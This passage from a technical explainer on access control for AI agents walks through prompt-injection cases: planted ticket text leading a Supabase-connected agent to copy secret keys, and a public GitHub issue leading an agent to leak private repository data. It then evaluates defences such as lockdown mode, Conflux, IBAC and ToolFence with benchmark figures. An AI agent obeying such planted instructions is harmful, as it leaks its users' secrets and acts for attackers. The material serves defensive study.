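
Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that the scenario is possible but disputes that the server bypasses row-level security. Supabase argues that the database still enforces those rules and that the server in the demonstration was running with a higher privilege. It also says that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

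For this attack, the distinction matters less than it seems. If the agent had used the developer's own account, with every rule enforced, it could still have read the keys, because she can. Only an account with fewer rights than hers would have helped:

| Agent's database account | Can it read the keys? | Can it write to the ticket? | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| service_role | Yes | Yes | Copy any table into the ticket |
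| The developer's own | Yes | Yes | Copy anything she may read |
| Read-only | Yes | No | Send the keys out through another tool, if the agent has one |
| Support tables only | No | Yes | Copy other customers' messages into the ticket |

Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only access. Willison points out that this removes one part of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. He still considers read-only access an enormous risk because people often give an agent several tools.

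Supabase also wrapped query results in warnings to the model not to follow any instructions in the results. One of its engineers wrote on Hacker News that the published attacks then stopped working, even on less capable models. Supabase later concluded that such measures had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data of a real service. A test database with invented customers has no secrets to leak, but an agent connected to it can't help with real tickets.

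### A public issue and a private repository

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrates a similar attack on GitHub, where developers store code in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository and post an issue, such as a bug report, on it. The test account had several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game.

The testers planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. Acting as the owner, they then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. With a relationship check at each step, the attack would go like this:

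1. The attacker posts the issue. Check(attacker, can_open_issue, repo:pacman) returns yes, because the repository is public.
2. The agent reads the issue for the owner. Check(owner, reader, repo:pacman) returns yes.
3. The agent reads the private repositories. Check(owner, reader, repo:private) returns yes for each of them.
4. The agent opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository and includes the private data. Check(owner, can_open_pull_request, repo:pacman) returns yes.
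5. The attacker reads the pull request. Check(attacker, reader, repo:pacman) returns yes.

The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary. By default, the app that ran the agent requires users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow".

A token restricted to the public repository would have stopped the attack at step 3. The owner would then need a different token for private work. Invariant Labs proposes a more flexible rule, under which an agent may use any repository but only one per session. Once the agent has read the Pac-Man issues, it can't open a private repository. The rule also blocks legitimate work across two repositories, such as publishing a bug fix that the owner first wrote in a private one.

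Neither restriction protects the game itself. An attacker could use a planted issue to instruct the agent to close every other issue or add faulty code, and the owner has the right to do both.

Invariant Labs sells software that enforces its rule. It showed one successful run, and General Analysis used a fictional company. The two demonstrations therefore show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed, especially against newer models.

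### GitHub's later changes

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching its server alone. Changes GitHub has made since then would have blocked parts of the attack. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories and blocking calls that contain exposed secrets, unless the user chooses to proceed. This could catch a leaked access key, but not a salary or a plan to move abroad, because neither looks like a credential.

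In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode, which shows the agent only text by people with push access, the right to change a repository's code directly. If the agent requests an issue by anybody else, it gets an error. The server also removes other people's comments. This is a relationship check with the author as the subject:

Check(author, can_push, repo:pacman)

The attacker's issue fails this check, so his instructions never reach the model. Every bug report from an ordinary user fails it too, although those reports are the main reason to have public issues. GitHub's documentation therefore recommends switching Lockdown Mode off for agents that sort issues or detect spam.

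A check on authors' access can also use the wrong identity. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a bug that affected lockdown mode on shared servers. The server looked up authors' access with the credentials of the first person who had logged in. According to Docker, later users could get wrong answers about whether a repository was private and whether an author had push access.

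### Adding the author's rights to the decision

Lockdown mode hides a stranger's text from the agent. Another approach lets the agent read the text but limits what it may do afterwards. In the Hacker News discussion of the Supabase demonstration, the commenter vidarh proposed that an agent processing a user's text should keep only the permissions it shares with that user. This resembles the idea David C relays, except that under vidarh's proposal, text from someone with more rights than the requester would not give the agent extra permissions.

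Let *W* be the requester and everyone else whose text influenced an action. The agent may use permission *p* on object *o* only if:

Check(*u*, *p*, *o*) for every *u* in *W*

Adding a person to *W* can remove permissions but never add any. These are the results for the main steps of the two attacks, assuming that anyone may propose a change to the public repository:

| Call, after the agent reads the planted text | May the requester do it? | May the attacker do it? | Result |
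|---|---|---|---|
| Read integration_tokens | Yes | No | Refused |
| Add a message to the attacker's ticket | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Read a private repository | Yes | No | Refused |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | Yes | Yes | Runs |

The rule stops both attacks by blocking the agent's attempt to read the private data. It would allow the writes because the attacker could post in those places himself.

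The order of the reads therefore matters. If the developer asks about the keys first and the tickets later in the same session, the agent reads the keys while she is the only person in *W*, so the check passes. It then reads the ticket, which contains an instruction to post the keys. The attacker may write to his own ticket, so the rule allows the write and the keys leak.

To prevent this, the system must also check that everyone who can see the ticket may read all of the message's sources, the same rule as for combined answers. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session stops the leak whichever repository the agent opens first.

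### How Conflux keeps track of authors

Siu and colleagues' framework includes a function that identifies which inputs contain the instructions the agent followed. They describe it as a theoretical requirement, because software would have to infer those inputs from the internals of a neural network. Without such a function, a system can't reliably limit *W* to the people whose instructions the agent followed.

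Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, avoid this problem by counting everyone whose text reached the model, whether or not it contained an instruction. They call these people principals. A principal can also be another agent, while a document or database counts through its recorded authors. The procedure has four main steps:

1. When the agent reads something, Conflux adds its authors to a list for the current task.
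2. When the model proposes an action, Conflux adds the authors of any arguments that affect whether the action is allowed.
3. The company's existing access-control system checks whether every principal on the list may perform the action. A single no blocks it, and so does any input with an unknown author.
4. Conflux repeats the check immediately before the action runs.

A company that uses ReBAC could have its relationship engine answer the query in the third step.

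A new document's author list must include every author listed for its sources. Otherwise, an employee could unknowingly copy the attacker's text into a memo, and the memo's author list would not include the attacker.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove, under five assumptions, that an action can't run unless everyone who influenced it has permission. Every action must go through the permission check, the records must identify everyone who influenced the model, and the software must apply the rule correctly. Permissions must not change between the final check and the action, and the list of principals must include at least one known author and no unknown ones.

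They consider the assumption about records the most contestable. For example, an attacker might control a gateway that delivers one colleague's message to the agent and withholds another's. The attacker has then influenced the agent without writing anything, and the records name only the colleague whose message was delivered.

The proof also covers permission to act, not confidentiality. Conflux has separate checks on who may read an input and who may see an output, but Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't prove that these prevent leaks. Both 2025 demonstrations ended in a leak, so the proof alone doesn't guarantee that Conflux would stop them.

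### The effect on attacks and useful work

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of choosing whose permissions to check. They used 351 symbolic cases, which describe people, permissions and delegated work without running a language model. In 208 cases, the system could complete the work with permission from everyone who influenced it. It should block another 95, and the remaining 48 were open to attack if it checked only the requester.

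| Whose permissions the system checks | Average number of principals | Vulnerable cases | Achievable tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester only | 1.00 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 208 |
| Everyone who may have written the text | 8.62 | 0 of 48 | 35 of 208 |
| Everyone who is known to have written it | 3.08 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 208 |

The zeros for attacks are expected because the rule blocks any action that a contributor isn't allowed to perform. The 35 blocked tasks are more informative. A company that knows only who could edit a shared document has to count everyone with edit access as an author, including people who never touched it. In these cases, that blocked 17% of the achievable work, compared with none when there was a reliable record of who wrote what.

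The last zero covers only tasks that the test counts as achievable, meaning that everyone who influenced them has permission. Conflux may still block legitimate tasks in which somebody without permission supplies the information.

In another test, a program explored every action a simulated agent could propose, up to a limit, and found no violation in five small models of the system. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also ran Conflux on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FORGE, but only on tasks that read data. They acknowledge that these runs do not measure how well it blocks harmful changes. The evidence supports the logic of the rule but does not yet show how well it performs with a real agent.

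### An honest ticket that the rule blocks

Suppose that Ana writes to the shop because it charged her twice for delivery. Cleo, who works in customer support, asks the agent to read the ticket and credit $12 to Ana's account. Cleo is allowed to issue credits, but customers are not. Ana's text is now part of the reason for the credit, so the system evaluates:

Check(user:cleo, can_credit, account:ana) and Check(customer:ana, can_credit, account:ana)

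The first answer is yes and the second is no, so the system refuses a legitimate credit. Much of customer support would have the same problem, because people often write to a company about things they can't change themselves.

One of Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's examples has the same structure. Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. Conflux allows the update only if Ben also has permission to make it. If his job is to inspect equipment and report on it, he may have no reason to hold that permission.

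Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest that an agent perform sensitive actions before it reads untrusted text, or read that text in a separate branch of the task. Cleo's agent could then finish an unrelated credit before opening Ana's ticket, but this doesn't help with Ana's own credit, which depends on what she wrote.

### A single-use exception

The shop needs a way to accept that Ana's text may influence one particular change, without allowing her to issue credits. The agent could prepare the credit, and ordinary code could show Cleo the account and the amount on a separate screen. If she confirms, the code stores the exact change as number 771 and writes this tuple:

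```
customer:ana   accepted_source   change:771
```

The change can run once, within the next ten minutes. For a requester *r*, a stored change *c* that uses permission *p* on object *o*, and the set *W* as before, the rule becomes:

Check(*r*, *p*, *o*) and, for every *u* in *W* other than *r*, either Check(*u*, *p*, *o*) or Check(*u*, accepted_source, *c*)

The enforcement point also compares the call with the stored change. If Ana's ticket contained hidden instructions, the results would be:

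| Call while Cleo handles the ticket | Check on Cleo only | Check on Cleo and Ana | With the exception for change 771 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Ana $12, as Cleo confirmed | Runs | Refused | Runs |
| Credit Ana $1,200 | Runs | Refused | Refused |
| Credit another customer $12 | Runs | Refused | Refused |
| Add a reply to Ana's ticket | Runs | Runs | Runs |

Only someone who could make the change without the agent should be able to grant the exception. Cleo qualifies to approve a $12 credit, but a larger one might need her manager. Ana doesn't qualify, and neither does the agent, because instructions in a ticket could lead it to approve the change. If another customer's text also influenced the credit, Cleo would have to accept that source too. She can still make a mistake, such as confirming a credit for a charge that never happened.

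Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe a similar single-use grant that specifies the action, the resource and the arguments, and can expire. Its issuer can't grant more authority than they have. But the current version of Conflux doesn't have these grants enabled, so it would refuse Ana's credit. The proof doesn't cover these grants either.

A busy shop may prefer a standing exception that lets any ticket trigger a credit of up to $20. This saves Cleo from confirming every small credit, but an attacker who files 5,000 tickets could get the agent to pay out $100,000. The shop could instead limit the agent's rights to what Cleo's stated task needs.

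### Exceptions in GitHub's workflows

GitHub already uses a coarser kind of author check in Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs agents on repositories automatically. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how the feature ranks each issue or comment by its author's relationship to the repository and hides anything below a chosen level. Text by owners, members and collaborators counts as "approved". Text by outside contributors ranks lower, and text by strangers lower still. By default, agents on public repositories see only approved text, according to the documentation for *GitHub Integrity Filtering*.

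A repository maintainer can let an outsider's issue through by adding a label. Another setting gives a thumbs-up the same effect, but by default only if it comes from someone whose own text would count as approved, so an outsider can't approve his own issue this way. A label can't let through text by someone the maintainers have blocked.

These exceptions are much broader than Cleo's, because her confirmation covers only one credit. A label admits the whole issue, including any instruction the maintainer overlooked in a long bug report, and the agent may then act on it with any permission the workflow has.

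The filter also doesn't stop an agent from moving data between repositories. GitHub Next says the software tracks private data but can't yet prevent leaks. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma Security researchers got private data out through Agentic Workflows with a single public issue, over a year after Invariant Labs had done so through the MCP server. If a workflow has to read issues from strangers, its token should not grant access to private repositories.

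## Permissions narrowed to the task the user asked for

Cleo's exception lets a customer's text influence one change that she has confirmed. Intent-based access control (IBAC) sets a similar limit on a whole task. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a short list of permitted calls, and the agent can make only those calls. If a developer asks the agent to list support tickets, it can't open the table of secret keys, even though the developer is allowed to read both.

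This limit is meant to prevent harms within the same account that a relationship check allows. The permission list is hard to get right because a model has to write it from a sentence such as "email Ana the meeting notes".

### How a request becomes tuples

IBAC's developer explains the procedure, which uses OpenFGA, in *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t*:

1. Ordinary code loads the user's address book.
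2. A separate model, the intent parser, reads the user's message and the address book. It sees no documents, emails or web pages.
3. The parser lists the calls the request needs, each with its target, such as sending email to one particular address.
4. The application writes each permitted call to OpenFGA as a tuple with an expiry time.
5. The enforcement point looks for a matching tuple before every tool call. If it finds none, it refuses the call, and the application can ask the user for permission.

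The parser adds about 5.5 seconds to each request, and each check takes about nine milliseconds. An operator can also block some calls, such as operating system commands, for everyone. A block overrides any permission, so a parser mistake or a careless approval can't let a blocked call through.

When the task ends, the application should delete the tuples created for it. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* warns that if the deletion fails, the permissions outlast the task, which is a good reason to give them an expiry time too. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* also describes limiting the number of calls, but the application has to supply the current count with each check.

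### "Email Ana the meeting notes"

Suppose that Ben has the meeting notes open and asks his assistant to email them to Ana. Ordinary code supplies the file's identifier, and the parser finds her address in his contacts. A simplified policy could look like this:

```
model
  schema 1.1

type task

type call
  relations
    define granted: [task with not_expired]
    define blocked: [task:*]
    define can_run: granted but not blocked

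condition not_expired(expires_at: timestamp, current_time: timestamp) {
  current_time < expires_at
}
```

The application writes the first three tuples for Ben's request. The operator wrote the last one when setting up the system:

```
task:81   granted   call:look_up_contact/ana            (expires after ten minutes)
task:81   granted   call:read_file/notes-0610           (expires after ten minutes)
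task:81   granted   call:send_email/ana@example.com     (expires after ten minutes)
task:*    blocked   call:run_shell
```

These tuples say nothing about Ben's own rights, so the enforcement point still has to check those. For a requester *r*, an agent *a*, a task *t* and a call *c* that uses permission *p* on object *o*, it requires:

Check(*r*, *p*, *o*) and Check(*a*, delegate, *r*) and Check(*t*, can_run, *c*)

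Now suppose that an outsider has planted instructions in the notes:

| Call during the task | May Ben do it? | Granted for this task? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Email the notes to Ana | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| Email the notes to a stranger | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read Ben's payslips | Yes | No | Refused |
| Email Ana a false payment request | Yes | Yes | Runs |

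The task's tuples prevent the agent from emailing the stranger, even if the planted text has completely misled the model. Without those tuples, all five calls would run, because Ben may read his own files and write to anyone.

The last call succeeds because the tuple covers Ana's address but not the text of the message. The agent could falsely tell her that a supplier has a new bank account, and she would be more likely to believe it coming from Ben. Limiting the task to one email wouldn't help, since the agent could add the false claim to the message with the notes. The application could attach the file to a fixed message and accept no text from the model, but that wouldn't work if Ben had asked for a summary. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) that controls on actions do nothing about harmful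 text in general, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document.

### Keeping one task's permissions out of another

The tuples above grant permissions to a task, as OpenFGA recommends. Auth0's sample code first checks whether the user, Carla, started the task, and then whether her scheduling agent may call the tool. Because the second check uses the agent as its subject instead of the task, the agent can use permissions from somebody else's task during Carla's, as the assistant that Ana and Ben shared could. A tuple left over from a failed deletion would have the same effect.

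Permissions can also get lost when agents work together. *"Allowed To" Is Not Enough* (Ladhani and Chandrashekar, 2026), a talk by two Motorola Solutions engineers, proposes putting the list of permitted actions in a signed token that travels with the work. Other services could then verify the list without querying a central database. But a signed token normally remains valid until it expires, whereas an application can delete a tuple at any time.

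### When a permission is missing

IBAC's parser can interpret requests in two modes. Strict mode grants only what the user explicitly asked for. Permissive mode adds likely steps, so "prepare for my meeting" also covers searching documents and looking up attendees. The operator chooses one mode for the whole system.

If the agent needs something that isn't on the list, the application asks the user. For an agent that works in the background, Auth0 suggests sending the request to the user's phone. OpenFGA's guide shows how to store broader answers, such as "always allow this". If Ben gives that answer when his assistant wants to send an email, every later task will have that permission, including tasks where the assistant reads planted text.

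An attacker can also use these requests to reach the user. In an example from the developer's post, someone asks where a dinner is, and the calendar contains a planted instruction to create an event with an outsider. The agent tries ten times, IBAC blocks every attempt, and the agent finally answers the question. If each blocked attempt led to a request for approval, the user would have to say no ten times.

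### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FORGE and Conflux, puts an agent in simulated applications and combines ordinary tasks with planted instructions. It then inspects the applications to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. It has 97 user tasks and 27 injected goals in four suites, which make 629 pairs. *ToolFence* sorts the pairs by whether the attack needs a tool that the user's task doesn't:

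| Suite | Attack uses only the task's own tools | Attack needs another tool | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 42 of 144 pairs (29%) | 102 | None |
| Slack | 19 of 105 pairs (18%) | 86 | None |
| Workspace | 18 of 240 pairs (8%) | 222 | None |
| Travel | 6 of 140 pairs (4%) | 114 | 20 |

IBAC's developer ran 40 user tasks against six injected goals in each mode. That makes 240 runs, which matches the Workspace suite, where the agent handles email, calendars and files:

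| Mode | Successful attacks | User's task completed, without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 of 240 | 33.3% |
| Permissive | 3 of 240 | 65.8% |

The completion rates correspond to 80 and 158 of the 240 runs, so they probably measure completion while the agent was under attack. The three attacks succeeded because the parser had given the agent permission to change any calendar entry or email anyone. Strict mode, which had granted permission only for specific recipients and events, blocked all three.

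The zero is a weaker result than it looks. In 222 of the 240 Workspace pairs, a plain list of the tools the task needs would stop the attack. Only the other 18 test whether naming the target in the tuple helps. The number of attacks IBAC stopped also depends on how many would have succeeded without it. That varies greatly between models, and the post doesn't name the model used. Narisetty and colleagues found that every Workspace attack they tried on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, failed even without a defence.

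The developer estimates that strict mode would complete about 80% of tasks if users approved the missing permissions, which he says were for steps they would readily approve, such as searching for a file. To reach that rate and still block every attack, users would have to approve every legitimate request and refuse every injected one. Approving everything would allow the most tasks to be completed but would also let the attacks through.

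The post also compares IBAC with CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a program and tracks where each value in it came from. The 77% task completion it cites for CaMeL comes from a test with OpenAI's o3, while *ToolFence* reports 45.2% for CaMeL under attack with Qwen3-max. Because the choice of model makes such a large difference, the gap between 77% and IBAC's 65.8% is weak evidence about the two designs.

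### Why these scores don't cover other people's accounts

The published Workspace examples all take place within one user's account. Narisetty and colleagues describe one in which the user asks about his appointments, and planted text tells the agent to forward a security code from his mailbox and delete the email. A relationship check would approve both steps, because the user is allowed to forward and delete his own email. In the dinner example, the agent tries to add an event to the user's own calendar.

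AgentDojo scores therefore mainly show how well a defence prevents harms within the same account. They can help a company that already checks ownership decide whether to add task permissions, but they don't show that task permissions could replace the ownership check.

In the invented shop, each control catches something the other misses. Suppose that in the two rows with a planted review, Ana has asked only for a summary of the reviews:

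| Attempted cancellation | Ownership check only | Task permission only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's order, at her request | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Ana's order, because of a planted review | Runs | Refused | Refused |
| Ben's order, because of a planted review | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Ben's order, at Ana's request | Refused | Runs | Refused |

The second row is the kettle review, which the relationship check couldn't stop. The last row shows a dishonest requester. If Ana asks the agent to cancel order 52, the parser interprets her request correctly and grants permission to cancel that order. The grant records what she asked for, so only the ownership check can establish that the order isn't hers.

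### The model that writes the permissions

IBAC uses a model to write part of its access policy, which ScopeGate forbids. If an attacker misleads the parser, OpenFGA will enforce the wrong permissions. The developer replies that the parser reads only the user's message and address book, before the agent opens anything an outsider has written. Text planted in the meeting notes can mislead the agent, but it can't change the list of permissions because the list has already been set.

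This is a good defence for Ben's request, because he named the recipient and had the file open, but it assumes that his message contains only his own words. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that an attacker may trick a user into pasting in untrusted text. *ToolFence* documents a similar failure. In a test with 285 unauthorized calls, its strictest permissions let five through, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking where the number came from can't detect this, because it came from the user.

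The reply also doesn't help with vague requests, which the parser can misinterpret even without an attacker. "Schedule a meeting" could mean only creating a calendar event, or it could include checking when people are free, booking a room and messaging the team. A narrow interpretation leads to more approval requests, while a broad one grants more permissions that an attacker could exploit through planted text. Auth0 considers this problem unsolved.

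Names can also be ambiguous. Ben may know two people called Ana, but OpenFGA needs an exact address. When a name is unclear, Auth0 advises asking the user instead of falling back on a broader permission.

Files are harder to identify than people. IBAC's developer keeps recent files and calendar entries away from the parser because outsiders may have influenced them. But if Ben asks for "the notes from my last meeting" without opening them first, the parser has no trusted way to tell which file he means. The agent then has to search for it, but strict mode doesn't grant permission to do so. The design Ladhani and Chandrashekar present gives the parser an index of documents. If that index includes files shared by outsiders, an attacker could name his own file "meeting notes" and have Ben's assistant send it to Ana.

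### Targets that appear only during the task

In some tasks, even a perfect parser couldn't list the targets in advance. Suppose Ben asks his assistant to pay the bill in a particular file. The account number is in the bill, which the parser must not read. The parser can either grant permission to pay any account, which is dangerous, or leave out the payment permission and let the application ask Ben later. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it contains a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. They call tasks like this the deepest open problem for these defences.

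*ToolFence* offers a partial solution, in which a permission can specify where a value must come from instead of the value itself. Before the agent reads anything, a model could write this permission for Ben's bill:

| Part of the payment | What the permission allows |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The account in the bill |
| Amount | The amount in the bill |
| Number of payments | One |

When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary code checks that the account and amount appear in what the file-reading tool returned during this session. The payment fails if the agent uses a different account from a planted message or hasn't read the bill yet.

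This doesn't help if the attacker wrote the bill, because his account then comes from the right place. The company could add a relationship check like the one for merchants' payouts. For an account *b* and a supplier *s*, it would require:

Check(*b*, verified_account, *s*)

The bill would then determine which supplier to pay, but it couldn't introduce a new account for that supplier.

ToolFence also handles missing permissions differently from IBAC. A separate model reviews each one and decides whether the user's request justifies it, so the user gets fewer questions. The paper tests the contribution of each part with Llama 3.3 70B on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench:

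| Version | Successful attacks | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% |
| Without the checks on values | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| Without the review of missing permissions | 4.8% | 35.8% |

The checks on values provide much of the protection, and the reviews let the agent complete more tasks. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, while the task completion rate in the absence of attacks fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%.

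ToolFence did much worse against long attacks that spread their instructions over many records. With the same model, these succeeded in 29.4% of cases, down from 76.3% without a defence. According to *ToolFence*, such an attack can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the reviewing model may approve permissions that are too broad. The IBAC parser avoids this exposure because it finishes before the agent reads any untrusted text. ToolFence handles missing permissions without asking the user, so its reviewer has to judge proposals from an agent that may already have been misled.

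### Attackers who know the defence

IBAC's AgentDojo test used attacks that existed before IBAC did. Narisetty and colleagues warn against relying on such tests. Earlier defences, which tried to make models recognise or ignore malicious text, also did well on them. When other researchers adapted their attacks to 12 of those defences, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules outside the agent's model, with an attack designed for it. A model writes Progent's rules and can extend them after seeing tool results, so an attacker has a better chance of influencing it than the IBAC parser. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, and the testers ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites against every injected goal, three times. These are the average rates of successful attacks:

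| Suite | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did no better on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their changes made the attack less persuasive to the agent, so the attack's weakness may explain its low success rate as much as the defence does. They tested only one handwritten attack on one small model. The study hasn't been peer-reviewed, and their company builds security tools of this kind.

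Progent also made the agent less useful. Average task completion under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the Workspace suite, where no attack had succeeded even without Progent, completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5%.

Narisetty and colleagues leave attacks that use only calls the rules already permit to future work. The false payment request to Ana is one such attack. Ben's own request gave the agent permission to write to her, so the attacker doesn't have to mislead the parser or find a bug in the check.
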